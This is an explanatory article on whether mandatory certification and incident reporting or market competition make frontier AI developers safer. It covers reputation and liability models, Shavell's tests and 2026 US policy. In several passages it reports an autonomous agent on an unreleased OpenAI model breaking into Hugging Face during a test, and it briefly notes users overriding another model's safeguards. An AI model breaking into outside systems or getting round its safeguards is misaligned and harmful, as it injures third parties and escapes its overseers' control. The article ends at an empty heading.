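# Whether mandatory certification and incident reporting make frontier AI developers safer than market competition

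## Certification, incident reporting and competition as routes to safety

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which write software, answer questions in law or biology, and increasingly act on computers without a person directing each step. These models can do harm, and people disagree about what makes their developers careful. Some want the law to require developers to prove that a model is safe before release and to report what goes wrong afterwards. Others think competition for customers does more to make developers careful, provided courts make them pay for the damage they cause. Many people take positions in between, such as relying on private auditors or on an agreement among developers to slow down.

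"Frontier" is a relative term. The policy analyst Adam Conner put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly in the lead in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). He also listed Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft as American developers of frontier models, and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI as Chinese ones. Since the leading edge keeps moving, lawmakers need a fixed test. US state laws use the amount of computing a developer used in training and, for the fullest duties, its revenue. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill pending in the House of Representatives, would cover systems that took over $100 million of computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

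### Harms to users and harms to outsiders

The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review by over 100 experts, sorts the risks of these models by cause into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic effects such as disruption of the labour market. Who bears the harm matters more than its cause for judging how much competition can reduce these risks.

If an accountancy firm loses money because its AI assistant gets the tax rules wrong, it can move to another supplier, which gives the developer a reason to fix the fault. This works only if the firm notices the error, traces the loss to the assistant and has a better supplier to go to. Where nobody checks the assistant's advice, competition does little to protect even its users.

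Competition protects outsiders less than it protects customers. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent running on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. Broadband Breakfast reported that the breach began during an internal test of a model that OpenAI had not released. Hugging Face could not have protected itself by choosing another supplier, and no customer had bought the model. Competition helps even less with malicious use, because a criminal who gets working attack code from a model has what he wanted, and if he switches developers, he will choose the one that refuses him least.

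The hazard externality is the part of the risk from one developer's speed that falls on others and that the developer does not take into account. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened, can put some of that cost back on the developer. A finding that competition improves a product for its buyers does not show how competition affects everyone else, but many arguments about competition and safety confuse the two effects.

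### What each route consists of

Certification is a legally required finding, made before something is used or sold, that it meets a set standard. A public authority or a body it authorises makes the finding. The main kinds of certification cover a design, an individual product or an organisation, and cars are subject to all three. In the European Union, a manufacturer must get the design of a new model approved before selling it. In Britain, most cars over three years old must pass a yearly roadworthiness test, and the garages that carry out the test must also be authorised.

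These checks catch different faults. Examining a car's design can reveal a weak brake that every copy would share, but not a loose bolt in one car. Certifying an organisation is the most indirect method, because the authority examines staff, equipment and procedures and trusts them to produce sound work that it never inspects.

A safety mark from a private laboratory counts as mandatory certification only if the law requires it. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, wants AI model testers to resemble Underwriters Laboratories, which has independent standards and a long tradition of testing how products fail. He warns against the example of the credit rating agencies, which took fees from the banks whose securities they rated and gave top grades to many risky ones before the financial crisis. A voluntary mark from a tester like Underwriters Laboratories helps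 buyers choose, so it works through competition.

A government can also control releases without certifying anything, as the United States did in 2026. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, invites developers to give federal agencies up to 30 days with a model before other partners receive it. Under section 3(c) of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), this may not be read as a mandatory licence. Ten days later the Commerce Department used its export control powers to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports that users could override Fable's safeguards. Anthropic could not restrict access by nationality, so it switched the models off worldwide until the department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026).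 OpenAI then released its next model, GPT-5.6, only as a limited preview at the government's request.

Conner, writing for the Center for American Progress, a progressive advocacy organisation, called the result a licensing system in all but name. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, makes much the same judgement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) considered the order by itself, found that it stopped short of formal licensing, and pointed to the gaps that open if major developers decline to take part. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted in October that the administration had still not released its review framework. Without a published standard, a developer cannot easily know in advance what its model has to pass, and outsiders cannot check whether it passed.

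Incident reporting is the duty or practice of telling an authority about accidents, dangerous failures or near misses within a set time. A near miss is a failure that could have caused serious harm but did not. The same industry can have both voluntary and mandatory reporting. In the United States, for example, a doctor who suspects that a drug caused a bad reaction may report it to the regulator, while the manufacturer must report the serious reactions it learns of.

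Whether to publish the reports is a separate choice. Confidentiality makes it easier for people to admit mistakes, while publication lets customers, insurers and rival firms learn from them. Lorica pointed out, though, that the details of an AI incident may also help attackers. Much also depends on how an incident is defined. The AI Kill Switch Act would cover only events outside structured testing, but the Hugging Face breach began during a test.

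Companies can compete for customers on price, capability or safety. A family choosing a car may compare price, range on a full tank and crash-test ratings, and a manufacturer that does badly on any of these loses some sales. However, the family cannot work out a crash-test rating in the showroom. In the United States, a federal agency crashes cars with dummies inside, shares the data with the public and sets national safety standards, according to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*.

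There is little public information of this kind about AI models. The Commerce Department centre that tests them has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and in August members of Congress began asking why it had stopped publishing its safety reports on particular systems. Buyers can quickly compare models on price and capability scores, but to compare them on safety they have to rely heavily on what each developer chooses to disclose.

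### Holding one route fixed

The crash test serves both routes, and most dangerous industries combine them. Airlines compete on fares while flying aircraft whose designs a regulator has approved. Drug companies compete to get their products through a compulsory approval process. Because the two routes operate together, there is no clear answer to whether rules or competition made flying safe. It is more useful to ask how much safer flying becomes when the rules tighten and competition stays the same, or when new airlines enter and the rules stay the same.

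| | Little competition | Strong competition |
|---|---|---|
| **No compulsory certification or reporting** | A public body supervising its own plants, as the US Atomic Energy Commission did with nuclear weapons production | Frontier AI up to 2024 |
| **Compulsory certification and reporting** | A regional electricity monopoly with a licensed reactor | Passenger airlines |

Comparing cells along a row would show the effect of competition, and comparing them down a column would show the effect of rules, if nothing else differed, but in these examples nearly everything else does. A weapons plant and a chatbot fail in different ways, so the table can't serve as data. The cells are also matters of degree. Frontier AI now falls between the top right cell and the one below it, because some laws require developers to submit reports but not to obtain certification.

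Rules and competition also affect each other, which makes their effects on safety harder to separate. An expensive certificate can drive small firms out of a market, and intense competition can lead firms to lobby for an easier test. A researcher who finds fewer accidents after a rule took effect may therefore be measuring the effect of having fewer competitors.

### What would count as evidence

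Comparing accidents before and after a change in the law is misleading when technology is improving anyway. Suppose accidents in an industry fall by 5 per cent a year because engineers keep making better machines. After ten years, the rate is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, of its starting level. A useless rule introduced at the start would appear to have cut accidents by about 40 per cent. Repealing a useful rule could also appear to have reduced accidents, if the rule's effect was small compared with the trend.

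A natural experiment gets round this. Some event that nobody arranged for the purpose of research, such as a law that stops at a state border, splits similar firms into a group that the change affects and a group that it does not. With A for the accident rate in the affected group, B for the rate in the other, and 0 and 1 for before and after, the researcher estimates

effect = (A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀).

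If the rate falls from 100 to 60 where the rule applies and from 100 to 70 where it does not, the rule's estimated effect is −10, and the other 30 points of the fall are attributed to the general trend. The method assumes that both groups would have moved in parallel without the rule, which critics can usually find some reason to doubt. It is poorly suited to frontier AI because there are few developers, and a law in a state as important to the industry as California covers nearly all the American ones, leaving hardly any others to compare them with.

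Catastrophes are rare, so there is little data from which to estimate their risk. If the chance of a disaster is p every year, independent of other years, the chance of ten years without one is (1 − p)¹⁰. At p = 0.25 that is almost 6 per cent, so a decade without a disaster does not rule out a yearly risk of one in four by the usual 5 per cent standard. Even a century without one would rule out only yearly risks above about 3 per cent. Aviation partly avoids this problem because there are millions of flights to study.

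Researchers in other fields study near misses and small accidents in place of large ones, assuming that they share causes, as they sometimes do. But an AI model giving wrong tax advice may have little in common with one evading human oversight, and reducing the first fault may not reduce the second.

An authority setting a certification standard and an insurer setting a premium both have few past failures to work from. For this reason Lorica, who is wary of new regulation, doubts that a market in AI insurance would work. Bengio and colleagues say governments face an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm. Economists try to make up for the missing data with models of how firms behave in a race. These models show what follows from their assumptions, but other evidence is needed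 to tell whether those assumptions fit real developers.

Counts of reports need even more caution than counts of accidents, because they depend on both the number of incidents and the share that people report. Suppose an industry has 100 incidents a year and people report a tenth of them. If a new reporting duty raises that share to 40 per cent while incidents fall by half, reports double from 10 to 20 even though safety has improved. Reports can also fall while incidents rise, when firms learn to keep quiet. The better studies therefore look at outcomes that are hard to hide, such as deaths or destroyed aircraft.

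Published safety frameworks are weaker evidence than either. These are a company's own rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025. This count measures effort and doesn't show whether the frameworks prevented any harm.

### The law in December 2026

Some developers now have legal duties to disclose and report, but no US law requires a licence before they release a model. Since January, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. In the European Union, the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess their risks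 and report serious incidents. Congress has passed none of the federal bills on frontier AI, including the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before release, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The White House has instead used a voluntary accord. Its six signatories have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A federal task force warned developers in October that it would not tolerate late notification of incidents, but it discussed no new rules at its first meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January and want binding safeguards, but the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*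 (2026) found no clear consensus on what a final law would contain.

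## The case for relying on market competition

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, believes AI developers already have enough reason to be careful. "The market forces are already there," he told Dreamforce, a business conference in San Francisco, in September 2026, "we don't need any new laws." Ingham (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI needs no new laws or regulations*, also reported that he advised companies to run as fast as they can and to pause if something feels out of control. A few days earlier, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had called on the leading developers to slow down so that safety work could catch up. Huang called choosing between speed and safety "a false choice", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*.

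Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a similar argument on the same day. He wrote that developers have a strong incentive to work on alignment, which means getting a model to do what people intend, because "people won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them". Business Today quoted his prediction that "any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind". As an example, he said Meta had held back its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, without waiting for its rivals to do the same.

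Both men have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips on which developers train and run the largest models, so it gains when they race. It has also built its strategy around open-weight models, which anyone can download. Xataka's *Jensen Huang, CEO de Nvidia* pointed out that costly rules would hurt that strategy more than they would hurt OpenAI or Anthropic. Meta sells AI products but trails the leading developers, and a joint slowdown could constrain it before it caught up. But scholars without such a financial stake have made much the same argument for decades.

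Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues for permissionless innovation, the principle that inventors should not need anyone's approval before they build or sell something. In the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, he contrasted this with the precautionary principle, which he described as a "mother, may I" approach to policy. ECAEF's *How America risks regulating itself* explains that the precautionary principle requires inventors to show that a product is safe before releasing it, while under permissionless innovation the government steps in once there is evidence of harm.

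Most of these people want some law. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* describes Thierer's ideal government as one that enforces existing laws and helps industry regulate itself through "soft law", such as voluntary standards. Thierer asked Congress for a national framework that favours growth and keeps out European-style regulation in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* (2025). CNA's *AI firms should not get regulatory waivers, Nvidia CEO says on podcast* reports that Huang would accept more rules for particular products, such as robotaxis, but objects to blanket rules for AI. He objects just as firmly to giving developers any relief from antitrust or product liability law.

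### The premises

The argument holds only if buyers want reliable systems and can tell which systems are reliable. Developers that sell unsafe systems must also lose sales, lose lawsuits and pay more for insurance, and competing developers must try more ways of making AI safe than a regulator would.

Buyers want reliability. An airline that lets an agent rebook stranded passengers, for example, does not want it to cancel the wrong flights. Developers know this, and *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal paper on how courts should judge harm done by AI, observes that large technology companies increasingly advertise their safety measures to set themselves apart.

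Several developers trying different methods of keeping agents under control can be more likely to find one that works than a regulator who prescribes a single method. If each method has a 20 per cent chance of working, the regulator has a 20 per cent chance of picking a good one. If five developers each try a different method, and the methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent.

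An essay from the Civitas Institute, a think tank in Texas, warns that heavy regulation could lock in less safe model designs, training procedures and tests. It cites the economist Kip Viscusi, who argued that courts and regulators scrutinise new risks more severely than familiar ones, which can hold back new products that are safer than existing ones. *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (2024) objects to licensing because the approval standard is rigid and shields large firms from newcomers. Viscusi's point applies to courts as well as regulators, so it is also a problem for anyone who wants to replace rules with lawsuits.

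Five developers amount to five separate experiments only if their methods differ. If they all train and test their models in much the same way, the chance of success stays near 20 per cent. Someone also has to find out which method worked, and the others have to adopt it. But if methods are easy to copy, a developer that pays for safety research gives much of the benefit to its rivals. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) predicts that developers will spend too little on such research for this reason, and because the costs come early.

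A regulator can also set a result that every model must reach and let developers compete over how to reach it, as governments often do with limits on car exhaust. Defenders of competition can answer that nobody yet knows how to measure the right result for AI, and that a bad measure would lead all five developers to pursue the wrong goal. To address this worry, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that private bodies compete in setting the standards too.

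### When a good reputation is worth keeping

The economists Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler set out the classic version of the argument about lost sales in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981). They asked why a seller would keep its promises about quality if buyers could not check the goods before paying and no court would enforce them afterwards.

In their model, buyers discover a product's quality when they use it. If the quality is poor, other buyers find out and nobody buys from that seller again. A seller who cheats by charging the price of good work for bad work therefore makes one large gain but gives up all later profit. Sellers earn more by being honest if that later profit is worth more than the single gain.

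This can happen only if the price stays above the cost of good work, since otherwise an honest seller has no extra profit to lose. Klein and Leffler thought that rivals would compete for that profit by spending on things such as brand advertising, which become worthless if the seller loses its reputation. Customers can treat that spending as a deposit. The model thus supports competition among firms with valuable brands and healthy margins, but not competition that pushes prices down to cost.

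The condition for a developer is short. Let C be the cost it saves by cutting safety work, p the chance that customers find out, and V the value today of the future profit it would lose if they did. Cutting gains C and loses pV on average, so it does not pay when

pV > C.

Suppose a developer could save $200 million by skipping some of the tests on a new model. It earns $500 million a year from its customers, all of whom would leave if they found out. It discounts the future at 10 per cent a year, so $1.10 next year is worth $1 today. An endless income of $500 million a year is then worth 500/0.10, or $5 billion. If p is the chance that customers find out, skipping the tests loses money on average when p is above 200/5,000, or 4 per cent.

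| Chance that customers find out | Expected loss from skipping the tests | Saving | Does skipping pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $2,500 million | $200 million | No |
| 10% | $500 million | $200 million | No |
| 4% | $200 million | $200 million | Breaks even |
| 1% | $50 million | $200 million | Yes |

The upper rows strongly support the case for market competition. Customers need only a modest chance of discovering a flaw, and one expert can inform the rest. In 1994 a mathematics professor noticed that Intel's Pentium chip sometimes got division wrong. Few owners would ever have encountered the error, but the news spread, and replacing the chips cost Intel hundreds of millions of dollars.

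However, this threshold assumes that every customer leaves. If only a fifth left, V would fall to $1 billion and the developer would skip the tests unless p was above 20 per cent. Customers who have built their business around one supplier's model may well stay.

### Liability and insurance

Reputation protects customers, and defenders of market competition rely on the courts to protect everyone else. Jensen Huang said that companies shipping unsafe products face civil and possibly criminal liability. His answer to calls for new rules was "we have lots of laws and regulations. Apply it" (TechSpot, *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut*, 2026). Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, likewise said that labs face "significant liability if their models cause harm" (Asianet Newsable, *META’s Zuckerberg, Wang Push Back On Calls To Slow AI Progress*).

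Liability adds a term to the condition. If L is the compensation that the developer can expect to pay because it cut safety work, cutting does not pay when

pV + L > C.

In the bottom row of the table, the developer expects to lose only $50 million in profit by skipping the tests. Skipping them also adds two percentage points to the chance of an accident that would cost outsiders $10 billion, which raises the expected harm by $200 million. If victims always recovered everything, skipping the tests would have an expected cost to the developer of $250 million, and it would run them. If victims recovered half, that cost would fall to $150 million and the developer would skip the tests. In this example, liability changes the developer's decision only if courts make it pay for more than three-quarters of the harm.

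That standard is demanding for AI, because a victim has to show which system caused the harm and that the developer is legally responsible for it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* warns that, without significant changes to the law, courts are unlikely to hold developers liable for various harms from interactions among many agents, because it is so hard to tell which agent caused them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* prefers private bodies to a regulator, but it also finds liability inadequate as a way to govern AI.

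Insurance could strengthen whatever liability there is. A developer may ignore a 1 per cent chance of being sued in five years, but it has to pay a premium now. If the insurer charges less to developers that test properly, careful work saves money straight away. This requires the insurer to be able to tell which developers those are. If it charges everyone the same, a developer with cover has less reason to take care than one without it, because the insurer will pay for the harm.

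*Operational Agency* proposes that courts look at documented features of an AI system, including how it pursues goals and what safety measures its makers built in. Insurers could use the same documents to set premiums. The paper compares this with cyber insurance, which began with broad, expensive policies and later developed specialised ones that require particular security controls and reward customers for having them.

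The AI insurance policies on sale are mostly for companies that use AI. Since 2018 Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has sold cover that pays out when an AI model performs worse than its supplier promised. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian start-up, and underwriters at Lloyd's of London began to offer cover for firms whose AI tools make costly mistakes. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up founded to insure AI agents, comes closer to what the theory requires because it links its cover to an audit against a safety standard. Other insurers want less exposure to AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from ordinary business liability cover.

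Insurance against a chatbot's mistakes gives suppliers some reason to make chatbots accurate, but it does little to stop an unreleased model from breaking into a third party's computers, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. Insurance exclusions can be useful, because a company that cannot insure a risk has to bear it, but they also suggest that insurers are not yet confident they can price it.

### Where the premises are weakest

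Buyers have the most trouble with faults that do not show in ordinary use. The developer in the table loses its customers only if a skipped test leads to a failure, someone notices the failure, and someone traces it to the developer. If each step has a 30 per cent chance once the previous one has happened, p is 0.3³, or 2.7 per cent, and skipping the tests is more profitable than running them.

The theory that market competition improves safety fits chips better than AI models. A division has one right answer that anybody can check, and a chipmaker cannot easily repair a chip it has sold. Huang told the *New York Times* podcaster Ezra Klein that Nvidia puts about 80 per cent of its effort into verification, while most AI labs put 80 per cent into capability. Dina (2026), in *'Don't ship the product'*, reported that Huang expects the labs' balance to reverse. He may be right, but by his figures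 market forces had not yet reversed it by September 2026.

Defenders reply that buyers can hire experts or rely on other people's tests. Huang backs third-party auditors. Zuckerberg called independent evaluators "industry best practice" and wanted more of them, according to Business Standard's *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*. This reply is good but limited. A published test by a competent outsider raises p for every customer at once, but the test depends on what developers let the outsider see. Xataka noted that Zuckerberg had stopped short of endorsing the deeper access that Anthropic wanted evaluators to have.

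The case for competition is weaker on harm to outsiders, since an agent aligned with its user may also help that user hurt others. Bengio and colleagues give the example of AI-generated sexual images of someone who did not consent to them. They add that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is spread across many people, delayed or hard to trace, and lawsuits also work worst in these cases.

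Some conservatives share the concern. The Washington Examiner's *Trusting the market on AI isn’t conservative. It’s dangerous* argues that markets depend on antitrust law, consumer protection and basic safeguards for children, and that waiting too long to regulate social media did nearly irreversible harm. Huang could agree that markets depend on such laws, since he wants existing law to apply in full, but the disagreement is over whether existing law covers the new harms.

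For rare disasters, p is small however alert customers are, because in most years a careless developer has no accident for them to notice. Liability for enormous damages can make up for this only in part, because a developer cannot pay more than it owns. Large accidents can also happen despite strong commercial incentives. In 2024, a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights around the world, as Xataka noted. CrowdStrike's customers cared a great deal about reliability, and it had every reason to please them. Defenders of market competition can fairly say that regulated industries have accidents too, and a single case cannot show which approach has fewer.

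Huang goes further on the worst risks, telling Klein that if developers really have no way to contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down". Someone would need the legal power to do that, and would have to know about the danger before the damage was done. It is hard to see how market forces would provide that power or that knowledge.

Zuckerberg argues that developers should use most of their computing power to serve customers and avoid racing towards AI that improves itself. Meta says it has committed to this. The promise may well reduce the risk of losing control of a model, but customers can't easily check how a company divides its computing power, so they can do little to reward companies that keep such promises.

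The last weakness is that some developers are impatient. A developer that fears rivals will soon overtake it, or that badly needs money this year, gives little weight to profit ten years away. If the developer in the table discounted the future at 50 per cent a year, V would fall from $5 billion to $1 billion and the threshold would rise from 4 to 20 per cent. Defenders can reply that leading developers have far more to lose than the developer in the table. TechSpot notes that some may be worth hundreds of billions of dollars. With V at $300 billion, a developer would not risk its reputation to save $200 million unless the chance of discovery was below 0.07 per cent.

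This reply addresses only the cost of the tests. Testing also takes time, and Bengio and colleagues say that a developer that delays a release risks losing market share to a less cautious one. Klein made a similar point to Huang, citing a letter in which more than 1,300 employees of AI labs said that each company was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Huang rejected this, saying that nobody was pushing the labs to ship untested products and calling them "companies with agency".

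A company that is free to delay a release for testing can still lose business by doing so. If a three-month delay costs the $300 billion developer 2 per cent of its future business, the tests cost it another $6 billion, and running them pays only if the chance of discovery is above about 2 per cent. A higher valuation would not help much, because it would raise the losses from being late and from being caught in the same proportion.

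## The case for mandatory certification and incident reporting

If the law requires every developer to pass the same tests, a careful company can delay a release without losing customers to careless competitors covered by that law. Supporters of mandatory certification also doubt that lawsuits can do enough to prevent the worst accidents.

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist who helped create modern AI, wants developers to convince a federal regulator that a model is safe before they release it. On a podcast in October 2026, he compared this to the Food and Drug Administration's approval process, which he said takes about $1 billion worth of work for a new drug. He said such a process "seems like the very least we should have for AI", according to Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI*. Financial Express noted that he has not called for AI development to stop.

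Hinton's proposal would move the burden of proof from the victim to the developer, so a model would stay off the market if the evidence about its safety were unclear. This would also delay some safe models.

A rule about release would also not cover accidents during internal tests, such as the Hugging Face breach. Under drug law, a company must clear its plans with the FDA before it tries a new drug on people, so Hinton's comparison would also support checks during development.

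### What the proposals would require

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues proposed requiring a licence to release a frontier model widely, and possibly to develop one. The paper's 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all of them necessarily endorsed every claim. They argued that regulation should start before release because thieves can steal a model from the laboratory and developers often use models internally first. They pointed out that in the United States even an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before it can fly.

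They wanted licences only for AI that could cause large-scale harm, and only if milder rules looked inadequate. In 2023 they thought licensing existing models might burden developers out of proportion to the risk. Meanwhile, regulators could write standards, collect information, require companies to report accidents above a certain severity, and fine companies that broke the rules.

*Certified Safe* (2024) describes a possible approval process modeled on the certification of aircraft designs. Before training a model with more than a set amount of computing, a developer would apply for permission, giving its timetable, security measures and estimates of the model's abilities. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to test each one. If the finished model met every requirement, the regulator would approve it for stated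 uses, with conditions that continue after release.

The same proposal describes why this would be difficult. A developer might use an unapproved model internally, and nobody yet has a complete list of requirements or reliable experiments to test them. Supporters accept that these problems need work, but want to start before an accident forces the government to improvise.

Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic member of Congress from Seattle, proposed a framework on 1 October 2026 that would require every AI company to hold a federal charter, as national banks do. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reported that Congress would approve companies worth $1 billion or more, and a new authority would approve the rest. High-risk systems would have to pass tests in isolated government facilities before release. Executives would have to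 certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury, and federal inspectors could order a shutdown.

Congresswoman Pramila Jayapal's reasons resemble Hinton's. *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026), published by her office, argues that AI harms can spread too fast for later enforcement to stop them, and that fines neither repair the damage nor truly deter companies from repeating it. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, endorsed the plan in Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter*, comparing AI companies with banks, drug makers and nuclear operators.

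Much of the charter has little to do with accidents. Companies would have to recognise unions, stay out of search and social media, and choose between owning AI infrastructure and owning AI systems. Jayapal confirmed that Amazon's cloud business would face that choice (Saxena, 2026, *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*). She sees these terms as part of safety because she blames the harms on market structure and the pursuit of profit. But a company with a safe model could still lose its charter over a labour dispute.

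Some of the safety terms are also too broad to apply as written. In The Capitol Forum's *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026), Jayapal wrote that the charter would ban models that could escape human control, help build weapons of mass destruction or facilitate crime. The ban on facilitating crime could cover nearly every model on sale, since a model that writes good emails can help a fraudster. Her plan is still a framework, and a bill could define the terms more narrowly.

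### Shavell's four tests

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, offered a general way to choose between lawsuits and rules in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), which compares them on four questions.

| Question | Liability does better when | Regulation does better when |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk? | The company does | The authority does |
| Can the company pay for the harm? | It can pay in full | The harm exceeds its assets |
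| Would victims sue? | They can identify the company and prove their case | The company could often escape a lawsuit |
| What does administration cost? | Harm is rare, so there are few lawsuits | Lawsuits cost more than checking beforehand |

Developers' knowledge of their own models seems to favour leaving decisions to them. A developer knows how it trained the model and which safeguards failed in testing, and an official who knows less may order the wrong precautions. If the developer had to pay for all the harm it caused, it could use that knowledge to choose better precautions.

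But a company can know how to build a product without knowing what it will do. Anderljung and colleagues argued that dangerous capabilities can appear without warning and that developers may fail to detect them. A company may also not test for danger at all. According to *Certified Safe*, an American drug maker in 1937 checked a new liquid medicine for flavour, appearance and fragrance but not for toxicity, and it killed more than 100 people. An approval rule makes the company run the tests and give the results to the regulator, which then only has to judge them.

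Judging it still takes expertise. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that a regulator without enough expertise could fall into regulatory capture and come to serve the firms it oversees. They suggested using independent experts and making officials wait before joining a company they have regulated. The developer probably keeps some advantage on this test, more in choosing how to make a model safe than in deciding whether it is safe enough for everyone else.

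### When the harm exceeds the developer's value

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studied people and companies that cannot pay for all the harm they might cause. Someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of damage can lose only $30,000, so they have no more reason to avoid that accident than one that causes $30,000 of damage. Shavell also gave the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses.

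The same problem can arise for a developer worth $300 billion. Suppose that its new model has a 0.2 per cent chance of causing a disaster that would cost outsiders $5 trillion. For $2 billion it can add safeguards that halve the chance. Let c be the cost of the safeguards, d the reduction in the chance of disaster, H the harm and A the value of the company. Society gains from the safeguards when

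dH > c,

but if H is larger than A, they pay for the company only when

dA > c.

Here d is 0.001. The safeguards prevent $5 billion of expected harm, well above their cost, but they spare their developer an expected loss of only $300 million, so the developer would save money by leaving them out. The risk of losing customers doesn't change this, because reputational damage and compensation together cannot cost the owners more than the whole company.

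The developer has a stronger reason to take care if it owes compensation only when it was negligent, because the safeguards would then free it from all liability, including for the 0.1 per cent risk that remains. But skipping them would expose it to a 0.2 per cent chance of losing $300 billion, or $600 million on average, which is still less than the $2 billion the safeguards cost.

Defenders of liability can reply that leading developers may soon be worth far more. An opinion piece on Common Dreams in October 2026, citing the *New York Times*, put Anthropic's valuation in a planned share sale at nearly $2 trillion. At $2 trillion, the safeguards in the example would break even under strict liability, where the company pays whether or not it was careful. The problem is therefore worst for smaller developers and for the largest disasters. But market value mostly reflects hopes of future profit,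 so much of it could vanish after a disaster. The owners would still lose that money, which gives them a reason to take care, but the victims would not receive it.

A company that cannot pay for all the harm it might cause has little reason to insure against all of it voluntarily. If the person with $30,000 bought full cover, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that he would not otherwise bear. The law could make full cover compulsory, but insurers would still have to judge how careful each customer is. Shavell thought this was harder for behaviour, such as the training of reactor operators, than for safety equipment. It may also be impossible to find insurers able to pay out $5 trillion.

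The Common Dreams piece argues that insurance, bonds and compensation funds depend on money making up for harm afterwards, which it cannot do for an existential disaster. It therefore calls for a licence that requires independent testing, along with insurance and personal liability for directors who approve a model without due care.

### Escaping a lawsuit and the cost of checking

Even a rich company has less reason to be careful if its victims are unlikely to sue. The usual remedy, which Shavell (2008) explains in *Liability for Accidents*, is to raise the damages. If a company has to pay for only a fraction q of the harm it causes, courts can multiply damages by 1/q so that it pays the right amount on average. If victims of AI accidents can trace and prove one case in four, for example, courts should award four times the harm. But this remedy fails for the largest accidents. For an accident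 costing $100 billion, courts would have to award $400 billion, which is more than a developer with $300 billion could pay.

A law could require AI developers to keep records and disclose them after an accident, without requiring approval for anything. This could make accidents easier to trace, so more victims could prove their cases and q would rise. Someone who distrusts licences could therefore still support reporting, because it can strengthen liability.

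The best argument against requiring approval is its administrative cost. A regulator has to examine harmless models along with dangerous ones, while courts act only after someone is hurt. But lawsuits are expensive too. Shavell cited estimates that the legal system spends a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim.

Supporters answer that there are few frontier models to examine because few companies can afford to train one. *Certified Safe* put the cost of training the most capable models at over $100 million in 2024 and projected $1 billion by 2027. If approving a model took as much work as Hinton says approving a new drug does, approval might cost as much as training. That expense may be tolerable for a few frontier models, but it would be absurd for a small company's customer service bot. Users would also wait longer for useful models, and the regulator's budget would not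 reflect that delay.

The four tests do not all favor the same approach, and Shavell did not expect them to. In his 1984 paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, regulation falls short because the regulator lacks perfect information, and liability falls short because companies may escape lawsuits or be unable to pay. He concluded that it is generally best to use both. For AI, courts could handle bad tax advice while regulators concentrated on disasters too large for any developer to pay for. Jayapal's framework follows this reasoning in one respect, since it would leave existing liability law in force. Otherwise a certificate might protect companies from lawsuits, giving them less reason to fix dangers that the regulator had missed.

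### Why reporting may need compulsion

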